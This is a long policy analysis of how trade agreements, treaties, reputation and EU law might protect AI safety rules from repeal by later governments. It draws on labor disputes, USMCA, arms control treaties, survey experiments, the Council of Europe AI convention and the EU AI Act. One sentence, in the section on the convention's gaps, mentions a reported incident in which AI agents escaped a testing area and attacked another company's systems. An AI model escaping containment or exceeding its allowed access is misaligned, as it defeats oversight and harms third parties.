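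Guatemala did strengthen enforcement, but the trade case was probably not the main reason. In 2017 it restored the labor ministry's power to fine employers, a change the government had proposed in November 2016 to satisfy the International Labour Organization (ILO). The ILO closed its own complaint against the country in November 2018, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. The United States responded to its defeat in its next major trade agreement, the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA), which requires panels to presume that a labor violation affects trade unless the accused government proves otherwise.

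### Korea ratifies after losing

The EU had more success against South Korea. In their trade agreement, Korea had promised to respect fundamental labor rights and to keep working towards ratifying the ILO conventions that protect them. *Not That Assertive* (Nissen, 2022) explains that Korea tried to use the trade condition as a defense, arguing that difficulties faced by, for example, chauffeurs would not affect trade with Europe. In January 2021 the panel found that the promise on fundamental rights contained no such condition.

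The panel found that parts of Korea's union law broke the agreement, but rejected the EU's claim that Korea had done too little to ratify the conventions. Three months later Korea ratified three of the four conventions it had not yet joined. According to Agence Europe's *Seoul ratifies three fundamental conventions of International Labour Organization*, it left out the fourth, on forced labor, which conflicted with its laws on prison work.

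The Commission's top trade official presented the ratifications as proof that the agreement worked. Korea denied that the EU's complaint had caused its earlier progress. Some evidence supports the EU's view. Jeon reports in *Jung Sye-kyun* that in July 2020 Korea's prime minister urged parliament to pass the necessary bills and warned that the EU might retaliate. The agreement did not let the EU impose tariffs over labor rights, so he seems to have feared wider damage to relations.

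But Korea's government already wanted to ratify. President Moon Jae-in had promised to do so in his 2017 campaign, and the bills lapsed in one parliament before his party won a large majority in the next. The treaty probably helped his government persuade legislators, but it did not have to restrain a government that opposed ratification.

The EU was also cautious in its complaint. Nissen finds that the EU dropped the right to strike and avoided mentioning the export industries, which include Samsung and Hyundai. A government enforcing an AI agreement might likewise hesitate to challenge the largest developers. Korea has also been slow to carry out the ruling. In September 2025, advisory groups from both sides were still assessing its progress, according to the European Economic and Social Committee's *11th meeting of the EU-Korea Civil Society Forum*.

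### Mexico's trade and energy reforms

Mexico is a longer test of whether a trade agreement can lock in policies. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, its government cut tariffs, sold state companies and welcomed foreign investors. Investors had reason to doubt that these policies would last, because Mexico had nationalized its banks and required licenses for all imports during the 1982 debt crisis. Economists have often described the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), which took effect in January 1994, as a way to make the new policies credible.

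The peso collapsed within a year. In 1995 Mexico raised tariffs to 35% on clothing, shoes and leather goods from countries it had no trade agreement with, but kept cutting tariffs on American and Canadian goods. This is unusually good evidence for lock-in, because the same government in the same crisis treated trade covered by an agreement differently from other trade. However, President Ernesto Zedillo favored free trade and depended on an American rescue loan, so he was not a successor hostile to the agreement.

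Energy was that harder test. NAFTA had left Mexico's state oil monopoly alone. In 2013 President Enrique Peña Nieto amended the constitution to let private companies into oil and electricity, and the USMCA negotiators later planned an energy chapter. Andrés Manuel López Obrador, who opposed the reform, won the presidency in July 2018, and his representatives joined the talks before he took office. By the time Peña Nieto's government signed the agreement, the incoming government had weakened its protection for the reform by having the planned chapter replaced with a short one that recognized Mexico's ownership of its oil and gas and its right to change its constitution.

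Other parts of USMCA still limited how far Mexico could favor its state companies over American ones. In 2021 López Obrador changed the law so that the state electricity company's plants would supply the grid ahead of cheaper private ones. Mexican judges suspended the change, and in April 2022 he failed to win the two-thirds vote he needed to write his policy into the constitution.

The United States requested formal talks under USMCA in July 2022, complaining about the electricity law, delayed permits and favors to the state oil company. It could have asked for a panel that October, but President Biden left office in January 2025 without requesting one. His administration also wanted Mexico's help in limiting migration, which may explain its restraint.

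López Obrador's party and its allies won a much larger majority in June 2024. That October they amended the constitution to restore the state companies' leading role, and a 2025 law reserved at least 54% of electricity generation for the state. Domestic courts and the two-thirds vote needed to amend the constitution had delayed the reversal. The United States had a right to complain under USMCA but never took the case far enough to impose penalties on Mexico.

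The agreement has since become less secure. On 1 July 2026 each member had to decide whether to extend USMCA for 16 years, and the Trump administration refused, as Lawder (2026) reported in *US declines to extend North American trade deal*. USMCA remains in force until 2036, with a review every year. A member can leave sooner on six months' notice, but Mexico's economy minister said in Xinhua's *Mexico to formally seek 16-year USMCA extension* (2026) that none had given notice by late June.

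Market access gives a country a reason to keep a promise only if keeping it secures that access. *North America Trade Deal Faces Yearly Review* (Mendoza, 2026) reports that the United States now taxes about $20 billion of Canadian goods at 50%, although Canada is still a member of the agreement. Threatening a country with more tariffs is less effective if it expects tariffs whatever it does. Mexico still has much to lose because, according to the minister, most of its trade with the United States remained free of tariffs. The yearly reviews could give Washington new chances to press Mexico on energy, but an American official told reporters in July that the next talks would focus on industrial goods and economic security.

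### Protecting the absence of a rule

Trade agreements can also stop a government from adopting or keeping a protective rule. In February 2023 Mexico banned genetically modified corn in tortillas and planned to phase it out of other food and animal feed. The United States, which sells Mexico billions of dollars' worth of corn a year, asked for a dispute panel. The panel ruled in December 2024 that Mexico had not based its measures on a proper risk assessment, and Mexico withdrew them less than seven weeks later.

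Mexico's government had wanted to keep those measures, so its retreat suggests that a ruling backed by possible tariffs can change policy. But Trump was threatening Mexico with much larger tariffs that same week, so it is hard to tell how much the ruling itself contributed.

Rules on *source code*, the human-readable instructions that programmers write, apply to AI, unlike the food-safety rules behind the corn case. Article 19.16 of USMCA forbids a member country from demanding access to source code owned by a company from another member as a condition of selling or using the software. The ban also covers an "algorithm expressed in that source code". Regulators and courts may still obtain code for a "specific investigation, inspection, examination", enforcement action or court case, provided they protect it from unauthorized disclosure.

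For a Canadian regulator dealing with an American AI developer, the article would probably work like this:

| Demand | Likely result under Article 19.16 |
|---|---|
| Let officials test the model through its normal interface | Allowed, since they do not need the code |
| Publish a safety protocol | Allowed |
| Hand over code after a serious incident | Allowed under the exception |
| Deposit the code of every new model before sale | Probably forbidden |
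| Hand over model weights | Unclear, since weights are learned numbers, not written instructions |

Canada could try to defend a forbidden demand under USMCA's security exception, which lets each member take measures it considers necessary for its essential security. That defense would be stronger for a rule about biological weapons than for one about discrimination. The article does not restrict what the United States may demand of its own developers.

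American policy on these terms changed in October 2023. Five days before Biden signed Executive Order 14110, his trade representative withdrew support for similar proposals at the World Trade Organization, arguing that Congress needed room to regulate technology companies. The draft that negotiators published there in July 2024 contained no rule on source code. But the United States remained bound by USMCA and by a 2019 digital trade agreement with Japan that has much the same terms. These inherited agreements locked in limits on regulation even though the government had come to want more freedom to regulate.

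Trump's second administration has returned to such terms. Its October 2025 agreement with Malaysia bars Malaysia from making American companies hand over source code or other proprietary knowledge as a condition of doing business there, but places no such obligation on the United States. An agreement with Argentina, signed in February 2026, also has digital terms, including one on transfers of personal data to the United States. A country that accepts limits on its regulators in return for lower tariffs may find those limits hard to escape if it later wants to inspect AI models more closely.

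### A sample clause for AI testing

A non-regression clause for AI could borrow from these agreements and try to correct their faults:

1. Each Party shall require developers to give its testing agency access to every covered model at least 30 days before release.
2. No Party shall repeal, suspend, weaken or fail to enforce this requirement as it stood on the date this agreement entered into force.
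3. A Party may replace the requirement with another that gives at least the same protection.
4. A breach is presumed to affect trade between the Parties unless the Party accused of it proves otherwise.
5. If a panel finds a breach and the Party does not end it within 60 days, any other Party may suspend trade concessions of equivalent value.

The presumption in paragraph 4 would help, but a government could still rebut it. If its rule covered every model sold in the country, wherever the developer was based, repeal would free foreign and domestic developers alike from the 30-day wait. The government could then argue that its own companies had gained no advantage. If the rule covered models developed in the country, repeal would let its exporters release a month earlier than rivals elsewhere. That advantage would be much easier to prove than the savings of Guatemalan shipping companies. Removing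 the trade condition, as in Korea's promise on fundamental rights, would avoid the problem, if the other parties agreed.

The penalty in paragraph 5 depends on the commercial harm the repeal causes, not the danger it creates, and the same is true of an auditor's damages under an investment treaty. If the repeal cost foreign developers €40 million a year in sales, retaliation could not exceed about that amount, even if the untested models could help someone build a biological weapon.

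Paragraph 3 lets a government update an old rule, but it also invites disputes over what counts as the same protection. A new government might replace official tests with tests that companies run themselves and call the two equivalent. Non-enforcement would be even harder to prove. CAFTA-DR accepts a good-faith decision about how to allocate resources as a defense, and a government that had cut the testing agency's staff would surely use that defense. A duty to publish the number of models tested each year would give a panel a measure of enforcement.

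A trading partner also has to bring the case. A partner with its own AI companies might welcome the repeal as an excuse to drop its own rule, or might care more about the country's help on another matter, as the United States apparently did with Mexico. Even a determined partner would have to wait for a ruling, which took the corn panel 16 months, and models released without testing in the meantime would stay released.

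A president could also leave the agreement. A broad trade agreement would deter this much more than a separate AI treaty, because leaving it could end exporters' access to several countries' markets, while leaving the AI treaty would sacrifice little beyond the treaty itself. But a president who left the trade agreement over cars or steel would also end the promise on AI testing.

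## Reputation, public opinion and retaliation

Many promises about AI safety will have no court or tariff to enforce them. A government that breaks one could still lose support at home and trust abroad, and a rival might abandon the same restraint in response.

### What voters say about broken commitments

An *audience cost* is the support a leader loses at home by going back on a commitment to other countries. *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz 2007) provided the first direct evidence of it. Some Americans read that a president had threatened to stop an invasion and then done nothing. Others read that the president had stayed out from the start. Disapproval of the president was about 16 percentage points higher in the first group.

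Later experiments applied the method to international law by asking people about a policy and telling only a randomly chosen group that it would break the country's commitments. The table draws mainly on the review in Chilton and Linos's *Preferences and Compliance with International Law*.

| Researcher | Respondents | What the chosen group read | Shift towards compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomz | Americans | An embargo on Burma would violate international law | 17 points |
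| Wallace | 2,817 Americans, nationally representative | Torturing captured fighters would violate international law | 6 points |
| Chilton | 1,859 Americans recruited online | Solitary confinement violates a human rights treaty | 4 points |
| Chilton | 1,813 Americans recruited online | Continuing a bombing campaign would violate the laws of war | 12 points |
| Chaudoin | 2,500 Americans recruited online | Import limits would violate trade agreements | 11 points |

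Many elections are decided by smaller margins than these. But when Chilton and Mila Versteeg repeated the torture question with 2,159 Americans, opinion shifted by only 2 points, which could have been chance. In some countries the argument backfired. Appeals to international law on behalf of refugees moved Turkish opinion about 6 points in the opposite direction, an effect concentrated among supporters of the ruling party. Chilton and Linos link such results to places where popular nationalist leaders have attacked international law. A president who had campaigned against an AI treaty might create similar conditions in the United States.

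### People who have already made up their minds

Chaudoin (2014), in *Promises or Policies?*, tested whether a broken agreement matters to people who already hold a view on the policy. Respondents read about an American company that was losing business to cheaper European metal brackets, and learned that the president had decided to restrict imports. Some also read that this would violate trade agreements and that Europe would sue. Later in the survey, many of them also gave their opinion of free trade. Chaudoin (2012), a draft of the same study, gives the share who approved of the president's decision:

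| Opinion of free trade | Heard no argument against the limits | Heard that they broke an agreement | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| In favor | 57.6% | 52.4% | −5.2 points |
| No opinion | 73.5% | 59.5% | −14.0 points |
| Against | 95.2% | 88.9% | −6.3 points |

The changes among people with an opinion were small enough to be chance. Even the 14-point drop was of borderline statistical significance, and part of it may have come from hearing any objection at all, since a vague argument that did not mention an agreement lowered approval in the same group by 7.6 points. The importance of prior opinions is much clearer, as people's views on free trade explained about eleven times as much of the variation in approval as the argument they had read.

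Few voters have a firm opinion on how long officials should test an AI model, so a treaty might influence many of them at first. That influence would shrink if repeal became a campaign issue, because voters would then take sides on the rule itself.

### From a survey answer to a lost election

Everyone in an experiment's treatment group reads about the broken commitment, but most voters in an election may never hear of it. Suppose 30% do, and the news turns a tenth of them, or 3% of all voters, against the president's decision. If a tenth of those voters change their vote, the president loses 0.3% of the electorate. These numbers are invented, but they show how a 10-point effect in a survey can nearly disappear in an election. Chilton and Linos found little evidence that such shifts in opinion change policy.

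Voters also hear the president's side. *Strategies of Contestation*, a survey experiment on violations of torture, trade and chemical weapons agreements, found that governments can soften the reaction to an accusation, within limits set by what their supporters want from foreign policy. Good Authority's *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow?* (2026) describes surveys of Americans that Sabrina Arias and Lotem Bassan-Nygate conducted before and after Trump left the Paris Agreement in January 2025. Republican support for the agreement fell by 9.3 points. Trump's voters did not punish him for leaving, and some seem to have come to value the agreement less.

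Opinion on the Open Skies Treaty was similarly partisan. Fletcher Forum's *Polarization, the Open Skies Treaty, and the Future of U.S. Treaty Commitments* reports a survey in which different groups read different arguments about the treaty. Across these groups, an average of 74.5% of Democrats opposed leaving it and 67.7% of Republicans supported leaving.

A newly elected president who promised to scrap an AI rule keeps that promise to voters by breaking the treaty that protects the rule, and the previous president made the promise to other countries. Audience costs should therefore restrain the government that signed the treaty more than the successor it hoped to bind.

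### Whose reputation suffers?

The legal scholar Andrew Guzman argues that states keep agreements largely to protect their reputations, because a state that breaks its word finds it harder to make agreements later. Brewster (2009), in *The limits of reputation on compliance*, objects that governments decide whether to keep an agreement, and a government may leave office before the state suffers the consequences. For example, a president with two years left in office has little reason to worry that other countries might refuse to sign a treaty ten years from now.

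The damage that breaking a treaty does to a country's reputation also depends on what other governments blame. If they blame the president, the next one can repair the damage fairly easily. If they blame the voters, repair takes several elections. If they blame a constitution that lets any president abandon agreements, the country's reputation may hardly change whatever a president does, so presidents have little reputational reason to comply. Other governments would then expect American promises to be short-lived, and a president who wanted an AI treaty would have to offer more to get one.

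Brewster also doubts that a reputation for breaking commitments in one area carries over to others. If a Green party wins an election, other countries may expect it to keep environmental treaties more faithfully but to break a trade agreement that restricts environmental rules. Similarly, a president who left an AI treaty to help American developers would not necessarily seem less reliable as a military ally.

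The best evidence that leaving a treaty harms the departing state comes from Schmidt's *Damaged Relations*, which studied 222 cases between 1945 and 2010 in which one state was the first to leave a treaty that others kept. Schmidt counted how often other countries later ratified treaties to which the departing state already belonged. Over the seven years after an exit, the remaining members did so 7.9% less often than comparable countries outside the treaty. For a typical treaty with 25 remaining members, that is about 29 fewer ratifications out of an expected 368.

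Countries outside the treaty did not change their behavior, although they could also see the exit. This suggests that leaving damages a country's relations with particular partners more than its general reputation. When Trump left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, for example, the prime minister of Australia, which was not a party to the deal, expressed regret but noted that Trump had long promised to do so.

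Schmidt found no drop in ratifications before the exits, so worsening relations probably do not explain the result. Leaving a security or economic treaty also reduced cooperation on other subjects, while leaving a human rights or environmental treaty reduced it only within the same field. In this respect, an AI treaty on testing for discrimination would probably resemble a human rights treaty, while one limiting training would be closer to an arms control treaty.

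A loss of 7.9% is unlikely to stop a determined president. The loss builds up over seven years, mostly after the next election, and a president hostile to treaties may not want the lost agreements anyway.

### When a partner can respond in kind

Fear of retaliation can also influence voters. In a follow-up survey of about 500 people, Chaudoin gave different groups different reasons to oppose the import limits. Approval fell by 10 to 12 points whether people read that the limits would break a promise, violate international law or lead Europe to retaliate. The effects of retaliation and illegality were slightly larger and statistically clearer than the effect of a broken promise. As Chaudoin points out, countries can threaten retaliation without having an agreement.

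Retaliation in kind means answering a breach by dropping the same obligation. It works when each side's restraint protects the other. If two rivals limit their missiles and one then builds more, it has to expect the other to do the same, and may end up less safe than before. Retaliation in kind fails for rules that protect only a state's own people, as most human rights rules do.

In the earlier model of a hostile successor, a rival's response adds to the exit cost, *e*, only if the rival would otherwise have held back. A rival that was going to build the weapons anyway, or cannot afford them, adds nothing. A treaty can strengthen the threat of a response by defining what counts as a breach and giving each side inspections and data to detect one.

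### Three arms control treaties

The United States has left two major nuclear arms control treaties with Russia since 2001 and let another expire. These treaties should have been a favorable case for this kind of protection, because each side can do the other enormous harm.

#### Missile defense

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 kept American and Soviet defenses against long-range missiles very small. If one side could shoot down most incoming missiles, the other would want to build more so that some got through. In September 2000, Bill Clinton left the decision on building a national missile defense to his successor, citing doubts about the technology and the views of Russia and American allies. George W. Bush, who had campaigned on building one, spent much of 2001 seeking Russia's agreement to drop the treaty's limits, then gave six months' notice of withdrawal that December.

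The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty ended on 13 June 2002. The next day Russia renounced START II, an agreement that would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads but had never taken effect. This was a mild response. Vladimir Putin had called Bush's decision to withdraw a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia, and in May the two presidents had signed a new treaty to reduce their deployed warheads. Russia was short of money and its missiles were aging, so it could not credibly threaten a large buildup.

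Russia responded more strongly in 2018, when Putin presented new weapons, including one designed to evade missile defenses, as an answer to the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Bush had been out of office for nine years by then, so later governments faced the consequences of his decision, as they did with Spain's unpaid compensation to energy investors.

#### Intermediate-range missiles

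The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. In 2014 the Obama administration publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Obama kept the United States in the treaty, partly because European allies feared that leaving would restart an arms race on their continent. Trump announced in October 2018 that he would withdraw, citing the same violation and the growing stock of such missiles in China, which was not bound by the treaty.

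Russia suspended the treaty as soon as the United States did, in February 2019. The American withdrawal took effect that August, and 16 days later the United States tested a missile that the treaty had banned. Putin offered not to deploy such missiles where the United States had not, but NATO rejected the offer because it believed Russia had already deployed them. In August 2025, Russia declared that its self-imposed limit on deployment was over.

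Fear of Russia's response probably helped keep the United States in the treaty for several years after it detected the violation, although Obama was already sympathetic to arms control. His successor thought Russia was already doing what the treaty was meant to prevent, and the same fear did not stop him from withdrawing.

#### Long-range weapons

New START, signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads. In his first term Trump called it a "bad deal", according to the Baker Institute, but he never used his right to leave on three months' notice. He may have feared an unlimited Russian arsenal, or seen little point in leaving a treaty due to expire in February 2021. Joe Biden took office just in time to extend it for five years, the only extension the treaty allowed.

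Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023 but said that it would respect the treaty's limits. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to them for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. Trump called this a good idea, but his government never formally replied. He told the *New York Times*, "If it expires, it expires," in an interview published in January 2026 and quoted in NTD's *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires, Ending Binding Limits on Strategic Nuclear Arms*. The treaty expired on 5 February.

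The prospect of a Russian buildup evidently did not persuade Trump to accept even a temporary extension of the limits. One reason was that the limits left out weapons that worried his administration. Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* reports that a senior American official complained the next day about Russia's short-range nuclear weapons, which the treaty did not cover, and China's expanding arsenal.

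Neither side rushed to exploit its freedom. Russia said that it would act "responsibly", and *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. In July, *Гатилов* (Mamrov, 2026) reported Russia's envoy in Geneva as saying that Washington had not announced an increase in warheads but was ready to load more onto its existing forces. If both countries are still holding back without a treaty, that suggests some of their earlier restraint did not depend on one.

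Talks on replacing the lapsed treaty had not begun by late September, according to DeCamp (2026), in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that in November the three leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no plans for arms control talks.

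### Which AI rules a rival could protect

The US–China talks on AI have not produced a mutual limit on training frontier models, but such a limit would have much in common with these treaties. A president who wanted to lift it would have to expect China to lift its own. Other AI rules would get less protection from a partner's response:

| Obligation | A partner's response in kind | Pressure on the government that broke it |
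|---|---|---|
| Limit frontier training | Trains larger models | Strong, if the partner can catch up or pull ahead |
| Share reports of AI incidents | Stops sharing its own | Moderate, if those reports are useful |
| Test models for help with biological weapons | Stops testing its own models | Weak, since the partner would endanger itself as well |
| Test models for discrimination | Stops protecting its own citizens | Almost none |

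A partner is most likely to carry out a threat that does not hurt its own people. For example, it can withhold incident reports from one country while still sharing them with others, but dropping its biological tests would expose its own population to the untested models. Brewster raises the same difficulty about climate agreements, where shutting out a country that breaks its promises only makes the shared problem worse.

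The partner also has to be a serious competitor. If a dozen countries without frontier developers signed a limit on training with the United States, their threat to start training would not worry an American president. Similarly, Russia was weak in 2002, so the United States had little to fear from leaving the ABM Treaty.

### When fear speeds up an exit

Fear of a rival can keep a country in an agreement, but it can also drive the country out. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is restrained too. If Beijing held back its developers while believing that American companies were secretly advancing, it would have strong reason to defect.

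A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how little suspicion it might take for a government to abandon mutual restraint. Suppose an open race is worth 0 to the government and mutual restraint is worth 4. If the government leaves while its rival is honest, it gains a short lead before the race begins, which makes leaving worth 1 overall. If it stays while the rival secretly trains a stronger model, it loses 12.

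| | Rival is honest | Rival is cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 4 | −12 |
| Leave | 1 | 0 |

A government that is sure its rival is honest will stay, because staying is worth 4 and leaving is worth 1. If it thinks the chance of cheating is *q*, staying is worth 4 − 16*q* and leaving is worth 1 − *q*, so it should leave once *q* rises above 20%. It might leave even if it thinks the rival is probably honest and it much prefers mutual restraint to a race. If falling behind were worth −27 instead of −12, the threshold would drop to 10%. Less suspicion is enough to end the agreement when a lead in AI seems more decisive.

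Training is also easier to hide than a missile test. Satellites can find a large data center but cannot show what its computers are doing, and a developer could use better methods to make a model more capable while staying under a limit on computation. Two governments could therefore draw different conclusions from the same intelligence, as Obama and Trump did about whether Russia's violation justified leaving the INF Treaty. A president who had promised to lift the limit on training would need less evidence of Chinese cheating than the president who negotiated it.

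## What existing AI commitments would hold in place

No treaty limits AI training, so no president yet has to weigh the risks of breaking one. Governments have negotiated a convention on AI and human rights that is not yet in force, and have issued declarations that create no legal duties. The EU's AI Act binds 27 national governments and protects AI rules from any one of them far better than the convention or the declarations could.

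### What the Council of Europe convention requires

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. The Council's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026) calls it the first legally binding treaty on AI. The convention is about human rights, democracy and the rule of law, so it deals with harms such as discrimination and manipulated elections. It has no specific duties on biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control over AI.

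Article 1 of the Council of Europe's AI convention (2024) requires each party to "adopt or maintain appropriate legislative, administrative or other measures". This is not a non-regression clause, despite the word "maintain", because a party must always have appropriate measures but need not keep the ones it had when it joined. A new government could therefore repeal an AI law and argue that its remaining laws were enough.

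An explanatory report from the Council of Europe (2024) supports that argument. It lists simplifying existing regulation among a party's options and allows guidance and other measures with no legal force. A government accused of a breach would quote the report, although it is not an authoritative interpretation of the convention.

Article 16 comes closest to a rule on testing frontier models. It requires parties to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks of AI systems, including testing before first use "where appropriate". The article does not specify who does the testing or how long it lasts. A government that replaced 60 days of official testing with companies' own tests could plausibly claim to be complying.

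#### Private companies

Article 3 is stricter about governments' use of AI than about companies' use. Each party must apply the convention to its public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other private companies, a party can either apply the convention's main principles and obligations or take "other appropriate measures". These measures may be voluntary, according to the explanatory report. Each party must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies.

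Norway chose to apply the convention's obligations to companies, while Ukraine chose other measures. The drafters expected countries that took the looser option to change their approach as their regulation developed. But a party may amend its declaration at any time, so a country can also move to the looser option. A future Norwegian government could switch to voluntary measures without withdrawing from the convention. It would only have to write to the Council of Europe, and the convention sets no waiting period for the change.

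#### What the convention leaves out

The convention does not cover national defense, and parties do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security. According to the explanatory report, the convention still covers the civilian uses of a model that also has security uses.

The convention also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This is a large gap for frontier AI, because some of the most serious risks arise before release. The convention would probably not protect reporting duties like those in Biden's order. The July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing area might fall within the exception for harmful testing, but a government could dispute whether an attack on another company's systems interfered with anyone's human rights.

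Federal countries can limit their obligations further by reserving the right to apply the convention only as far as their division of powers allows, although it must always bind the central government. State governments with their own powers over a subject would only be encouraged to comply. If the United States ratified on these terms, the convention would do little to stop California from repealing SB 53.

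#### Oversight and disputes

Article 26 is more demanding. Each party must have at least one body that oversees compliance with the convention, and must ensure that this body is independent and has the "necessary powers, expertise and resources". A government that left the body without staff would have trouble arguing that it had complied. But the duty covers only this body, which need not be the agency that tests frontier models.

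Parties must also report on how they apply the convention, first within two years of joining and then periodically. A conference of the parties can discuss problems and make recommendations. Under Article 29, parties settle disputes by negotiation or any other peaceful means they choose. The convention doesn't set up a court or provide for compensation or trade penalties, so other governments could do little more than complain about a breach.

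A party that no longer wants to face complaints can withdraw under Article 35. Withdrawal takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month notice period, and no survival clause keeps the party's obligations in force after that. Turkey left the Istanbul Convention under the same notice terms in just over three months.

| What a new government does | Likely result under the convention |
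|---|---|
| Replaces a testing law with official guidance | Allowed, if the guidance is still an "appropriate" measure |
| Moves companies from binding rules to voluntary ones | Allowed, after it amends any declaration that promised more |
| Drops safety rules for military AI | Outside the convention |
| Leaves the oversight body without staff | Breach, with no penalty except criticism |
| Repeals every measure that addresses AI risks | Breach, with no penalty except criticism |
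| Leaves the convention | Free of its duties in about three to four months |

Courts would rarely add to this protection. Most of the duties fall on states and leave them a choice of measures, so an American judge would probably not enforce them without legislation from Congress. The convention requires accessible and effective remedies for human rights violations caused by AI, but only where a party's other international obligations already require them. Those other obligations would survive withdrawal from the convention, so a British government that left it would still have to answer to the European Court of Human Rights.

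### One ratification out of five

The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. On 23 October 2026, Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a Dutch government record, listed 21 signatories and one ratification. The ratification was the EU's, which the Council of Europe (2026) announced on 15 May. Treaty news on the Council of Europe's website showed no others in early December.

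The convention needs four more ratifications. Three must come from member states of the Council of Europe, and the EU is not one. Even if all four arrived in December 2026, the convention could not enter into force before April 2027.

Switzerland shows why that is unlikely. Its government decided in February 2025 to ratify the convention, but it wants to change Swiss law first. According to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the Swiss communications office OFCOM, public consultation on a draft law will begin only in spring 2027. The draft will cover transparency, data protection, discrimination, supervision and risk assessment. The convention appears to be helping create AI rules in Switzerland, as Simmons's agenda route would predict, before it can protect such rules in any country.

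#### What the American signature means

The United States signed the convention on 5 September 2024, four and a half months before Trump revoked Biden's AI order. Signing obliges the country only to avoid defeating the convention's object and purpose, not to adopt or keep any of the measures in the text.

Revoking the order almost certainly did not breach this duty. An act defeats a treaty's purpose when it makes later compliance pointless or impossible, as when a country sells an object it has just agreed to return. The United States could still have adopted whatever measures the convention required and then ratified it.

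Even full membership would probably have made little difference. If the convention had been in force for the United States on 20 January 2025, Trump could have revoked the reporting duties that day and argued that existing civil rights and consumer laws, together with the companies' voluntary safety policies, were appropriate measures. He could instead have given notice that day and ended American membership on 1 May, so the convention would have delayed the revocation by about fourteen weeks at most.

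### How EU law binds national governments

The AI Act is much harder for a single national government to escape. A newly elected parliament has no national statute to repeal, and national courts must set aside any law that conflicts with the Act. The European Commission can also sue a government that obstructs EU law, and the EU's Court of Justice can impose fines.

These fines are easier to collect than investment awards. In October 2021 the court ordered Poland to pay €1 million a day because it had not suspended a disciplinary chamber for judges. Poland refused to pay, so the Commission deducted the money from Poland's EU funds. Poland abolished the chamber the following year but replaced it with another body, and the dispute continued.

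The only lawful way for a country to leave the AI Act is to leave the EU. That normally takes up to two years from notice, and the country loses its place in the single market, as Britain did. No government would give that up only to abolish a rule on AI testing. A country would therefore lose far more by leaving the AI Act than by leaving a separate AI treaty.

The protection is weaker where the EU relies on national governments for enforcement. National authorities supervise most *high-risk* AI systems, the Act's term for uses such as hiring, policing and medical devices. Many governments were late in setting up these authorities. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation that postponed the high-risk duties, cites this lateness as one of its reasons. Governments that were slow to prepare for the rules therefore helped justify delaying them, whether or not they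 meant to.

The duties on frontier models are less exposed to this problem because only the Commission enforces them. A hostile French or German government could not quietly stop checking whether a developer had assessed its model's risks.

### Why EU law does not bind the EU

The AI Act restrains national governments because it takes precedence over their laws. The EU's legislature can change it, as it can any other EU regulation. A change proposed by the Commission needs a majority in the European Parliament and the support of at least 15 of the 27 governments, together representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Four governments that represent more than 35% of the population can block it.

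This kind of lock-in works best when elections in different countries produce different results, and works poorly when the same economic worries or pressure from the same companies affect most of Europe at once.

That happened in 2025. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), companies and member states worried that the high-risk duties would begin before the technical standards for meeting them were ready. The Commission proposed a delay on 19 November. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reported that negotiators had expected a deal in late April 2026, but a dispute over products already covered by their own safety laws delayed it. The negotiators reached agreement on 7 May.

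The amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to begin. The process took just over eight months, about as long as it might take to repeal an American agency rule. The delay counts as a reversal, although the Commission president who had proposed the Act was still in office.

| Subject | Original AI Act | After the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring, education and policing | Duties from 2 August 2026 | Duties from 2 December 2027 |
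| High-risk AI inside products such as medical devices | Duties from 2 August 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on sale | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2026 |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies must ensure a sufficient level | Companies must support its development |
| AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | No specific ban | Banned from 2 December 2026 |
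| General-purpose models, including frontier models | Duties from August 2025 | No change |

The delay will have some permanent effects. Systems already on the market when the high-risk duties begin are exempt unless their design later changes significantly or they are meant for public authorities, which have until August 2030 to comply. If a company launches a hiring tool in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design, it can keep selling the tool without ever meeting the duties. Under the original timetable, the tool would have had to meet them from launch.

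#### Cuts that the legislature refused

Parliament and the governments rejected some of what the Commission wanted. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) traces each change to the institution that proposed it. The Commission wanted the high-risk duties to begin once it confirmed that the standards were ready, or by final deadlines at the latest. Parliament and the governments insisted on fixed dates instead. The Commission also wanted to remove companies' duty to train their staff in AI, but Parliament kept a weaker version.

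Companies can decide for themselves that a system in a high-risk field poses no significant risk. The Commission proposed ending the requirement to register such systems in a public database. Cooley reports that the legislature kept the requirement but simplified the procedure. Parliament and the governments also added the ban on sexual images, which the Commission had not proposed.

The amendment also strengthened enforcement. It gave the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for most systems built on a general-purpose model when the same corporate group developed both, and for AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. In these cases, the office can inspect companies' premises, make their promises legally binding and fine them. If a company ignores its orders, the office can add daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover.

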